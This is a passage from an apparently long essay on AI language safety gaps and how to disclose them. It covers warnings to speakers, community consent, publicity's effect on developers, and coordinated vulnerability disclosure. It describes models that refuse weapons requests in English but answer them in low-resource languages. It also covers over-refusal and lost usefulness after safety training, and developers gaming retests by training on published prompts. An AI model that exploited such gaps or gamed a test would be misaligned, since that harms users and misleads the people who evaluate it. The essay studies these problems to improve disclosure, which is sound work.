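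Reye's syndrome offers evidence from outside the laboratory. In 1982 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated 600 to 1,200 cases a year. Reported cases then fell to 101 in 1986, apparently because parents gave their children less aspirin. An estimate and a count of reports are not strictly comparable, but the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Plough also said sales plummeted once people knew of the danger. The decline began years before a federal rule required the warning on labels, so news reports and doctors' advice probably caused much of it. Parents could also easily act on the news by buying a painkiller without aspirin. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen told the newspaper that Spanish-speaking parents like Ramirez's mother were still at risk.

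### What makes a warning usable

A warning must first be in a language its readers understand. The review *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels* found only one study of language choice, in which bilingual labels considerably improved understanding, especially among people who did not speak English. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes interviews with 511 Saudi patients, some of whom misunderstood partially translated labels because the text was in Arabic but the numbers were in English. Complicated instructions and implied dosage intervals also led to misunderstandings.

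A bad translation can be worse than none. *Pharmaceutical health care and Inuit language communications in Nunavut, Canada* notes that pharmacies often translate labels with commercial software, that errors are common, and that serious illness and death have resulted, according to anecdotal reports. A developer should therefore not let a model that is weak in Hausa translate the warning about itself into Hausa. Native speakers should write or at least check the warning.

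Developers should also test their warnings on readers, because people take cautious phrases more seriously in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied five languages and found that people were more likely to ignore expressions of uncertainty in Japanese than in English. Japanese readers could therefore ignore a warning that a model "may be less reliable", even if the same warning works in English.

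The warning should also name a risk and an alternative. "AI can make mistakes" does neither. A Ukrainian warning might read: "When you write in Ukrainian, this chatbot often leaves out crisis line numbers. If you are thinking about suicide, call the number below." Readers can act on this even if they speak only Ukrainian and have no other chatbot, as long as the crisis line answers in Ukrainian.

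### What a warning can cost a community

Headline writers can easily turn "This model is less safe in Hausa" into "Hausa is unsafe", which blames the language instead of the model. A platform might then screen Hausa messages more strictly, or an employer might tell staff to write only in English. Speakers could come to see their language as unfit for technology and use it less online, leaving even less text for training the next model. These harms are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them than for the finding that models are less safe in some languages.

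Some evidence suggests that a bad experience with an AI assistant in one language can reduce trust in it in another. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked 32 bilingual writers to produce charity advertisements in English and Spanish with an assistant that worked less well in Spanish. The 16 who started in Spanish later used its text generator ten times for their English advertisements, compared with 28 times for the 16 who started in English. The researchers conclude that writers wrongly applied their experience of the Spanish assistant to the English one.

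The experiment is small, and the group that started in English may simply have included keener users, since it also used the generator more in Spanish. The difference did no visible harm, as readers donated about as much after either group's advertisements. The writers had also used a weak assistant, not just read a warning about one. Still, the result is a reason for warnings to name the exact language and use affected, and to say where the tool works well if tests have shown it.

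### Who may speak for a language

Outsiders run many of the tests, and they may not know how a warning will sound to the people it describes. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address a similar problem. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use, and researchers should not portray them in terms of deficits. A paper that only ranks languages by how often models fail in them could portray their speakers that way.

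Two organizations show how community control can work. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings from Māori speakers to build its own speech recognition. It shares the data under a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, instead of giving it to any company that asks. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, involves speakers as translators, evaluators and co-authors. A tester who works this way can ask speakers whether a prompt is realistic, whether a reply is dangerous and how to word the warning. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* calls for African language communities to help define safety standards.

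But none of these bodies can speak for every user. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in several countries and no single institution that represents them. A Māori organization has a much better claim to speak for Māori, but its members may still disagree. A government might claim to speak for a minority language while persecuting the people who speak it. A community leader might prefer not to discuss suicide even when a young speaker needs the warning.

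A community's claim to control information also depends on what the information is. Stories, recordings and prompts that speakers contribute are in an important sense theirs, and testers should agree with them on how the material will be used before collecting it. The finding that a company's chatbot omits crisis numbers is mainly information about the company's product. Speakers should have a strong say in how a warning describes them, who delivers it and what other risks it might expose them to, but they have a weaker claim to stop other speakers from learning about a danger. If publication would put the speakers at risk, for example from a hostile government, their objection should count for much more.

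### When the victims are not the speakers

Suppose a model refuses weapons requests in English but answers them in a language with 200,000 speakers, while serving ordinary users of that language as well as anyone else. Nearly all the potential victims of those weapons would speak other languages.

None of the three grounds gives the speakers a right to have this gap published. They face no special risk when they use the chatbot, so they have nothing to consent to as users. They get the same protection as other customers, and they can't make an attack less likely by switching languages or calling a nurse. Publication could harm them by associating a small community with weapons. Speakers could fairly complain that the developer neglected their language, but that is a reason to fix the model and consult them about the repair.

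The public has an interest in knowing whether AI companies' safeguards work, since voters and legislators decide how to regulate those companies. But everyone shares this interest equally, and developers and researchers can largely satisfy it by saying that safeguards against weapons requests are weaker in some languages, without naming them. A business that offers the model in an affected language has a stronger claim to know which language it is, because attackers could use its chatbot.

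Before relying on this conclusion, a tester should check that ordinary users are unaffected. If the model also gives dangerous answers to people in despair, those people have a right to a warning. It can state that the chatbot responds badly to people in crisis and give a number to call, without describing the dangerous answers.

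## Does publicity make developers fix the gap?

A warning can lead people to avoid a chatbot that is less safe in their language, but only the developer can make the chatbot safer. Many supporters of publication expect bad publicity to push the developer to fix the gap. A developer loses almost nothing by leaving a gap that nobody outside the company knows about. Once the gap is public, it can damage the developer's reputation, drive away customers or attract a regulator, and fixing it may become the better choice for the company.

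Publicity works only if the publication names the developer. Vij and colleagues did not say which of their results belonged to Mistral Large and which to Gemma 2, so neither company had much to respond to. Outsiders must also be able to check the claim, or the developer can deny it. The people affected have to matter to the developer, either as paying customers or because the press or a regulator takes up their cause. Finally, there must be a way to fix the gap.

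Even a well-documented claim can end in a dispute over how to measure the problem. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups, which is another reasonable definition of fairness. A developer accused of giving more unsafe answers in Hausa could similarly point out that its model refuses fewer harmless questions in Hausa. Testers leave less room for this reply if they publish both rates.

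### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The closest test of publicity in AI is from facial analysis. Gender Shades, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, a set with far more women and darker-skinned people than earlier ones. All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women and almost none on lighter-skinned men.

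Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017. The paper did not name them, and the public learned the names from a *New York Times* article on February 9, 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
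|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and each had improved most for the group it had served worst. The new versions were not less accurate for others, since error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which makes it less likely that the improvements were a coincidence.

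Several problems weaken the comparison with Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had tested the two companies in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved as much as the named companies. The comparison covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which to name. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the publicity had reached at least one company the audit did not name.

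The dates also make it hard to credit publicity alone. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and only two weeks after the newspaper article. Two weeks is very little time to retrain, test and release such a product, so IBM had probably started before the public knew. It may have been responding to the private report, expecting bad press, or following plans it already had. Megvii appeared to respond least in public, at least in English, yet it achieved the largest reduction in errors for darker-skinned women, so a company's statements are a poor guide to what it is fixing.

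IBM's figures show why independent retesting matters. It reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the faces about which its software was more than 99% confident. Outsiders could find this discrepancy because Buolamwini and Gebru had described their test well enough for others to repeat it.

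The improvement also covered just one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Algorithms doing that task produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Similarly, a developer that fixes how its model handles weapons requests in Swahili after a critical paper may not improve how the model responds to Swahili speakers in crisis.

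### What later audits changed

Gender Shades is famous partly because it led companies to improve their products. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They concluded that it was fairly uncommon for audits to lead to consequences such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. But their collection includes audits of datasets and papers about how to audit, which give no particular company anything to fix, so the success rate is probably higher for audits that name a product.

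*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites Twitter's photo cropping as another success. Twitter used AI to choose which part of a picture to show in users' timelines. After users complained that it favoured white faces, the company tested the software, published the results and began showing most pictures uncropped in its phone apps. Removing the feature was a good solution because hardly anyone needed it. Removing Hausa from a chatbot would also end the unequal treatment, but it would hurt the people the audit was meant to help.

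Publicity can also become less effective when repeated. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a ranking that scores AI developers by how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition replaced many of the questions and covered a different set of companies, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. Some companies did disclose more because of the ranking, for example about how they protect their models from theft.

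The companies were less forthcoming about risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. The index suggests that good capability results help sell a model, while reported risks may invite lawsuits. If so, a ranking puts the least pressure on companies to disclose the information that would cost them the most, including language safety gaps.

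### How disclosure affects the speed of software patches

Software security offers a larger sample. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. If disclosure raised that chance to 2.5%, half would still be open after about 27 days.

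This estimate depends on separating the effect of publicity from the seriousness of the flaw, which is difficult. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, public flaws stayed open longer than privately reported ones, probably because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fix those first.

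After adjusting for severity, year and type of company, the post concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch. However, its numbers appear to show the opposite. In the kind of model it uses, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the coefficient for private reporting is positive on average. For a flaw of average severity, the model implies that companies patched privately reported flaws at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Publicity would therefore have been associated with faster patches only in 2003, the final year. The post describes the model's fit as very poor, so this result doesn't refute the 2010 study, but the post doesn't independently support that study either.

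A study of language gaps done this way would face the same problem. Researchers are more likely to report a gap privately if it involves weapons than if it involves poor responses to people in crisis, and a developer would probably work on the weapons gap first. Private reports could then seem to produce faster repairs even if publicizing a gap always sped up its repair.

### Facebook outside English

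Facebook's record shows that a company can leave a language gap unfixed for a long time when the affected users bring in little money. By 2021 people could post on Facebook in 110 languages, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations the company could review content in only 70. Moderation deals with what people write rather than what a model writes, but like chatbot safety it requires examples and qualified speakers in each language.

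The gap first became an international scandal in Myanmar. In 2018 a United Nations mission investigating the mass violence against the Rohingya minority called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective". By mid-2018 Facebook had more than 60 reviewers who knew Burmese, and it promised at least 100 by the end of the year. It also reported that in the second quarter of 2018 it found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user complained, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

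That is a large improvement in about six months, and one of the few fixes in a single language that has before-and-after figures. But the percentages cover only posts that Facebook removed, so they don't measure how much hate speech it missed. Facebook also published the figures itself, while under heavy criticism.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal company documents to the US government and the press. By 2020, two years after the United Nations inquiry, Facebook had improved its handling of hate speech in Burmese, which had caused the scandal. But one of the documents showed that it still had no software that year for detecting Burmese misinformation, a closely related problem (Euronews, 2021). It also had none for detecting hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the main languages of Ethiopia.

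Facebook knew about the danger. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that the company had placed Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk but had no misinformation software for any of them. According to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), the company had understood the depth of its language failings for years and done little about them. *The Facebook Papers reveal staggering failures in the Global South* (Elliott, Christopher and colleagues, 2021) notes that activists and journalists had publicly made the same accusation over the same period. But they could not prove it until the leak, because outsiders could not see which languages Facebook's software covered.

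Ethiopia's civil war began in November 2020. Amharic and Oromo were among more than a dozen languages that Facebook gave priority to in the first half of 2021, partly because of the "risk of offline violence", according to a document described in a report carried by KTVZ, a US broadcaster. Facebook also told reporters that over the previous two years it had added local experts and review capacity for Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. All of this work began before the leak, so the leak can't have caused it. The war is a more likely explanation, since Haugen said the company usually added languages "under crisis conditions".

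The additions came late. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, building even minimal moderation in a new language could take up to a year, and in late 2021 Facebook still had no software for detecting hate speech or misinformation in Ethiopia. In October 2021 Reuters found Amharic posts that called ethnic groups the enemy and threatened them with death. Amnesty International concluded in 2023 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans.

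Publicity probably helped in Myanmar, where it came with a United Nations inquiry and worldwide outrage, but it did not lead Facebook to check its other languages before the next crisis. A paper about one chatbot's failures in Hausa may lead the developer to fix them, but there is little reason to expect the developer to check Igbo as well unless someone asks about it.

### How a developer can respond without making users safer

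Publicity puts pressure on a developer to protect its reputation, but the developer may find it easier to drop the language than to fix the gap. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms must publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. Between its reports of October 2023 and March 2024, X, formerly Twitter, cut its moderators by almost 20% and the number of EU languages they covered from 11 to seven. Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish lost their moderators, according to Euronews (2024). X's representative argued that automated tools were more effective than people.

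X made the cuts even though it had to publish these numbers, but publishing them exposed the cuts. In May 2024 the European Commission cited the report when it demanded internal documents from X (*Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). A chatbot developer could make a similar cut less visibly by dropping a language from its supported list while the model kept answering in it. People using that language would be no safer, and the developer could say it had never promised them anything. If the developer blocked the language instead, people who speak only that language would lose the useful answers along with the dangerous ones.

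A developer can also make the model more cautious about everything in the language. This lowers the unsafe response rate, so a critic who publishes only that rate will record an improvement. Facebook's Arabic moderation was too strict in this way while its Amharic moderation was too lax. TIME reported that Facebook mistakenly banned a hashtag about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because its software confused the mosque with an armed group with a similar name.

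In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness in different languages. They compared each of four open models with a copy that no longer tended to refuse. Both versions answered 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, in each of six languages, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. A higher win rate for the copy meant that safety training had reduced usefulness more. Two equally good models would each win some of the time, so that rate is not the share of answers that safety training made worse.

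Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 lost more usefulness in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, although the training made them safer by similar amounts in all six languages. The effects on Llama 3.3 were closer to equal across languages. Across the four models, many results outside English showed what Yoon and colleagues call a "double penalty", in which users gain less safety than English speakers and lose more usefulness.

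Counting refusals would have missed much of this loss in quality. On two of the three question sets, the two versions refused almost equally often, yet the judge still preferred the copy's answers. The safety-trained models lost mostly because their answers were less practical and covered less. So someone who asks a sensitive medical question in Korean might get a polite reply without the details an English speaker would get.

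Qwen3 had the opposite pattern. The copy won 57.4% of comparisons in English but only 44.1% in Arabic and 45.0% in Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that often failed to activate outside English, so users still got detailed answers but lost protection. Their claim that safeguards "consistently" reduce usefulness more in other languages therefore doesn't hold for this model. A developer that closed Qwen3's gap by extending its English caution to Arabic would probably make its Arabic answers less useful.

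Critics can show these side effects by publishing over-refusal and the quality of harmless answers next to the unsafe response rate. The judge in this experiment was reasonably reliable. It chose the same winner as native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese in 88 to 93% of the cases where neither called a tie. But each speaker checked only about 100 comparisons, and nobody checked the judge in Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese.

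A third evasion is to train the model on the published test. A developer that has 300 Hausa prompts can teach the model to refuse those and close variants while it still answers other harmful requests. Raji and Buolamwini could not rule out something similar for facial analysis. Nobody had shared the photographs with the companies, but the paper described them well enough for a company to assemble a near copy. New prompts from native speakers test a repair better than the old ones do, and testers can hold some back from the start for this purpose.

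Retests can mislead even when everyone is honest. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) simulated many audits of simple statistical models before and after an update. Some ways of calculating the uncertainty led to clear verdicts more often, but also to more false findings that a gap had narrowed. A developer that announces a repair should therefore publish the scores from before and after, along with the uncertainty in the change between them.

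Developers can avoid reporting bad results by testing fewer languages or publishing less. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 391 employers, only 5% of which had posted one. In 96% of the posted audits, the ratios were above 0.80, meaning that the tool selected each group at more than 80% of the highest group's rate. Some employers that posted no audit may have decided that the law did not cover them, but those with poor results had the strongest reason to decide that.

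Publicity can also discourage developers from testing more languages. A developer that tests 50 languages will almost certainly find one in which its model is less safe, while a developer that tests seven may not. If journalists write only about the bad results, the more careful developer gets worse press. Rankings could correct for this by listing untested languages as untested instead of leaving them out, so that a developer doesn't look better for testing fewer.

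### Why a repair takes longer than a software patch

A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, then run the existing tests and release the result within weeks, but a language model has no such lines to change. The developer has to find out which requests fail, collect examples of good answers that native speakers have written or checked, and retrain the model. The developer must then test whether the model is safer on new requests, whether it now refuses harmless ones, and whether its behavior in other languages has become worse.

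Developers have little earlier safety research to build on for many languages. Yong and colleagues surveyed safety papers and found only one that included Afrikaans, and that paper covered about 30 languages. They recommend collecting more varied training data and studying how safety training in one language affects others. If the effects of that training carried over fully, a developer could make a model safer in hundreds of languages by training it in one.

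The evidence is mixed. In a 2024 experiment, Xiaochen Li, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach trained a small multilingual model to avoid toxic text, using only English examples. The chance that it would continue a sentence in a toxic way fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. That is a large improvement for very little effort, but avoiding toxic text is simpler than recognising a disguised weapons request or a hint of suicidal thoughts.

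Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model identically, except that one received 20,000 English safety examples where the other received ordinary instructions. On harmless questions, the judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English but 41.6% on average in four other languages. The English examples apparently made the model more cautious in English than in the other languages. Results for the released Llama 3.3 weakly suggest that targeted work helps. Thai is the only one of the five other languages that the model officially supports, and its safety training improved safety slightly more in Thai than in English.

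The record is less precise for large commercial models. The misuse gap reported in the 2023 GPT-4 study has shrunk considerably, but later tests don't show how long a deliberate repair would take. The closest comparisons are Facebook's six months in Burmese and up to a year for a new language, both of which are for moderation.

Some gaps can be partly fixed much faster. If a chatbot leaves out crisis line numbers in Ukrainian, its operator can add the right number to the system prompt or show it in a banner, and users could have it within days. System prompt instructions can also reduce unsafe answers, as those on Anthropic's chat site do for Claude Sonnet 5. But businesses that build on the model through the API write their own instructions, so they would have to make the change themselves, and they will not know to unless someone tells them about the gap.

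## What software security does with known weaknesses

Software makers have a similar problem with bugs, because they have to warn everyone who relies on a product without helping attackers. Over several decades, they and the researchers who find the bugs have settled on coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the maker. Much of this procedure would work for a language safety gap. But it is meant for flaws that have an attacker, a patch and a clear moment when they are gone, and a language gap may have none of these.

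### From secrecy to a deadline

In the early years of the internet, people who found a security flaw usually reported it only to the software's maker or to CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken such reports since 1988. Supporters of secrecy argued that criminals could not easily attack a flaw they didn't know about. But secrecy also gave makers little reason to fix flaws quickly, because their customers were unaware of them. In the 1990s, frustrated researchers turned to *full disclosure*, immediately posting every detail on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that administrators needed the details to defend their systems, and that only embarrassment made companies act. Makers replied that these posts helped criminals attack before a patch was available.

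In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the maker had fixed them. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, as objecting that this was still too slow because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". Paller also conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both the people who wanted faster publication and those who didn't.

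CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for disclosing a flaw and gives reasons against both extremes. Announcing a flaw immediately may not serve public safety if there is no sign that anyone is exploiting it. Staying silent until a fix exists doesn't work either. People who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force the maker to act, and the deadline gives them a reason to wait.

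### The procedure step by step

Suppose a researcher discovers that a clinic's booking app lets anyone read other patients' appointments. She sends the maker a private report that names the affected version, explains how to reproduce the flaw and describes what an attacker could do with it. The maker acknowledges the report, and its engineers try to reproduce the flaw. If they succeed, they write, test and release a patch.

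If the maker doesn't answer, the researcher can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the maker. They initially plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to reach the maker.

When the deadline arrives, the researcher or the coordinator publishes an advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. The flaw usually gets a CVE ID, a number in a public catalog that lets everyone refer to it by the same name. CERT/CC credits the finder unless she prefers otherwise, and it posts the maker's statement even when the maker disputes the finding.

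The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how companies should receive vulnerability reports and publish remedies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should investigate the reports and develop the remedies. ISO/IEC 29147 is meant for companies that choose to disclose vulnerabilities, so it is not binding by itself (ISO, 2018). ISO confirmed it in 2024 but now lists it for revision.

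Those who find software flaws set different deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team, looks for flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic now reports many flaws that its models find in other people's programs.

| Organization | Deadline in December 2026 | Announced change | Flaw already under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | – | Earlier, case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2, 2027, and 30 days from January 3, 2028 | 7 days |
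| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 1, 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

The deadline shrinks to a week when criminals are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy no longer keeps it from them and users who know about it can at least turn off the affected software.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began publishing a short notice within a week of each report. According to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but includes nothing about the flaw. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, was concerned about fixes that must pass through a second company before they reach users. A hospital whose chatbot runs on another company's model similarly depends on that company for fixes.

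### How AI shortened the deadlines

Both new schedules date from November 2026, and both organizations give AI as the reason. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers have the same AI tools, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. They can also use AI to work out what a patch repairs almost as soon as it appears, so Project Zero no longer waits an extra 30 days after a patch before publishing the details.

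Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) similarly argues that the old norms relied on two assumptions that no longer hold: that people fix bugs at human speed, and that two finders rarely find the same bug. Neither organization gives a figure for how often bugs are rediscovered, but both accounts fit the daily duplicate reports on the Linux security list.

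Project Zero is phasing in its shorter deadlines because software makers raised good objections. An immediate cut would have exposed users while makers were still speeding up their repairs. Makers might also rush to fix the flaws Project Zero had reported and neglect worse ones that had no deadline. Some might decide they could never meet the new deadline and stop trying.

Google and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix them. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Google's Project Zero uses one deadline for all flaws. CERT/CC has long held that a deadline shorter than 45 days wouldn't realistically help, because large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet.

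Disclosure deadlines can slip. Some of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

### What European law now requires

Makers' disclosure used to be largely voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). On September 11, 2026, the first duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act took effect for makers of connected devices and software. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

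The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it is slow, the authorities may tell them instead. A customer complaint or a news story can start the time limit for reporting, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The Act's remaining requirements, including a coordinated disclosure policy, apply from December 2027.

These duties would rarely cover a language safety gap, even if the chatbot counts as a product under the Act. The 24-hour duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and no such actor is involved when a chatbot responds badly to suicidal Ukrainian speakers. The Act also requires reports of severe incidents, but defines them by damage to data or functions, or by malicious code. A bad answer about suicide doesn't easily fit either definition. A misuse gap might qualify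 if the developer had evidence that criminals were using it, though that would stretch a law written mainly for break-ins.

### Where a language gap fits the procedure, and where it doesn't

A team of Hausa speakers might ask a chatbot the same 300 medical questions in Hausa and in English. The team might get 24 unsafe answers in Hausa and far fewer in English. It could easily report this to the developer privately.

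This finding is harder to confirm than a software flaw. The flaw in the booking app appears every time someone follows the steps, whereas this chatbot answers 92% of the Hausa questions safely and may answer the same question differently the next time. An engineer who tries three of the questions could easily see only safe answers. The developer needs all 300 questions, the rules the graders used, and people who can read Hausa. If it has no such staff, it may have to pay outsiders or trust the team that reported the problem.

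The developer then has nothing to patch in the usual sense. Suppose it updates the model, and the team finds 18 unsafe answers to 300 new questions of the same kind. The rate has fallen from 8% to 6%, which the developer might announce as a 25% improvement. But if the model had not changed, a drop at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The team would need about 1,250 questions in each round to clearly distinguish the same drop from chance. Even if the drop were real, it would be unclear whether a 6% rate counts as fixed.

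Software security has started to face this problem too. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero and a software maker often exchange several messages before they agree that a bug is fixed, especially when the code runs on the maker's own computers. Under the new policy, Project Zero publishes on the set date whether or not the bug is fixed, and describes separately how well users are protected. This would suit language gaps well, because researchers and developers would no longer have to agree on a passing score before publishing.

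A 30-day deadline would usually expire before a developer could retrain and retest a model in Hausa. AI can help a programmer write a patch, but the developer would still need native speakers to judge the model's answers. Facebook took about six months to improve its Burmese moderation, a similar job. Software makers' objections to Project Zero therefore apply strongly here. A developer with two Hausa speakers on contract might assign both to the published gap and neglect a worse one in Igbo because nobody had reported it.

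Software security has ways to handle flaws that are slow to fix. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises makers in a section heading to "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix". For a chatbot, that could mean answering Hausa questions about drug doses with a fixed message from a health ministry until the model is retrained. CERT/CC also allows more time for flaws that require changes to core parts of an operating system. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

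Project Zero's early notice is harder to copy. An attacker learns very little from "Product X has a flaw", but one who reads "Model X has a misuse gap in one language" can find the language with a short, easy search. The same notice about a protection gap would do almost no harm, but it would have to name the language to help the people at risk.

The same gap may affect several developers, since they all lack Hausa training data. CERT/CC is used to flaws that affect several makers, and it often notifies the others, even ones whose products turn out to be safe. But language gaps vary a great deal between models, as the Grok results show, whereas a flaw in a shared software component is usually present in every product that contains it. A report on one chatbot is a reason for other developers to test theirs, but it would be unfair to publish their names before someone has tested their chatbots.

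### The proposal for AI flaw reports

Many researchers want a version of coordinated disclosure designed for AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for a standard report form with rules for testers, disclosure programs with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports on. The position paper has 34 authors from computer science, security, law and other fields.

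In a companion article, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say a report should identify the system, when the flaw appeared, how to reproduce it, and which policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also say how often relevant prompts produce bad ones. Reports of a language gap need that rate. If a team testing a model in Hausa reported 24 unsafe answers out of 300, the developer couldn't dismiss the report on the grounds that its engineer had seen three good answers.

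A *safe harbor* is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers if there is no evidence that they broke its testing rules. A language test may involve sending thousands of dangerous requests from a script, and terms of service can forbid automated data collection. A university in Kano or a small charity has more to fear from a legal threat than a company whose business is testing models.

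The third change is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies concerned. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. That order makes sense for misuse gaps, but with a protection gap it means the people in danger find out last. Longpre and Appel do not list crisis lines, clinics or community groups among the recipients.

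*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI and introduces a form that can send one report to several organizations. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and the number of fields ranged from seven to 53. Most recorded the model's name but not its version or whether the reporter used the app or the API. A report that a model is less safe in a particular language would need both details, along with the language and the script.

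The form accepts any "flaw", which the researchers define as a condition or behavior that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers protection gaps as well as misuse gaps, because it requires neither malice nor past harm. Reports can also go to CERT/CC, whose experts can arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue CVE IDs, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced the system in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive its reports.

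### Which developers accept such reports

Most AI companies do not invite reports about what their models say. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Three of the 11 policies that took a position on *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, accepted reports of them, and 10 of the 22 that took a position on harmful output accepted reports of it.

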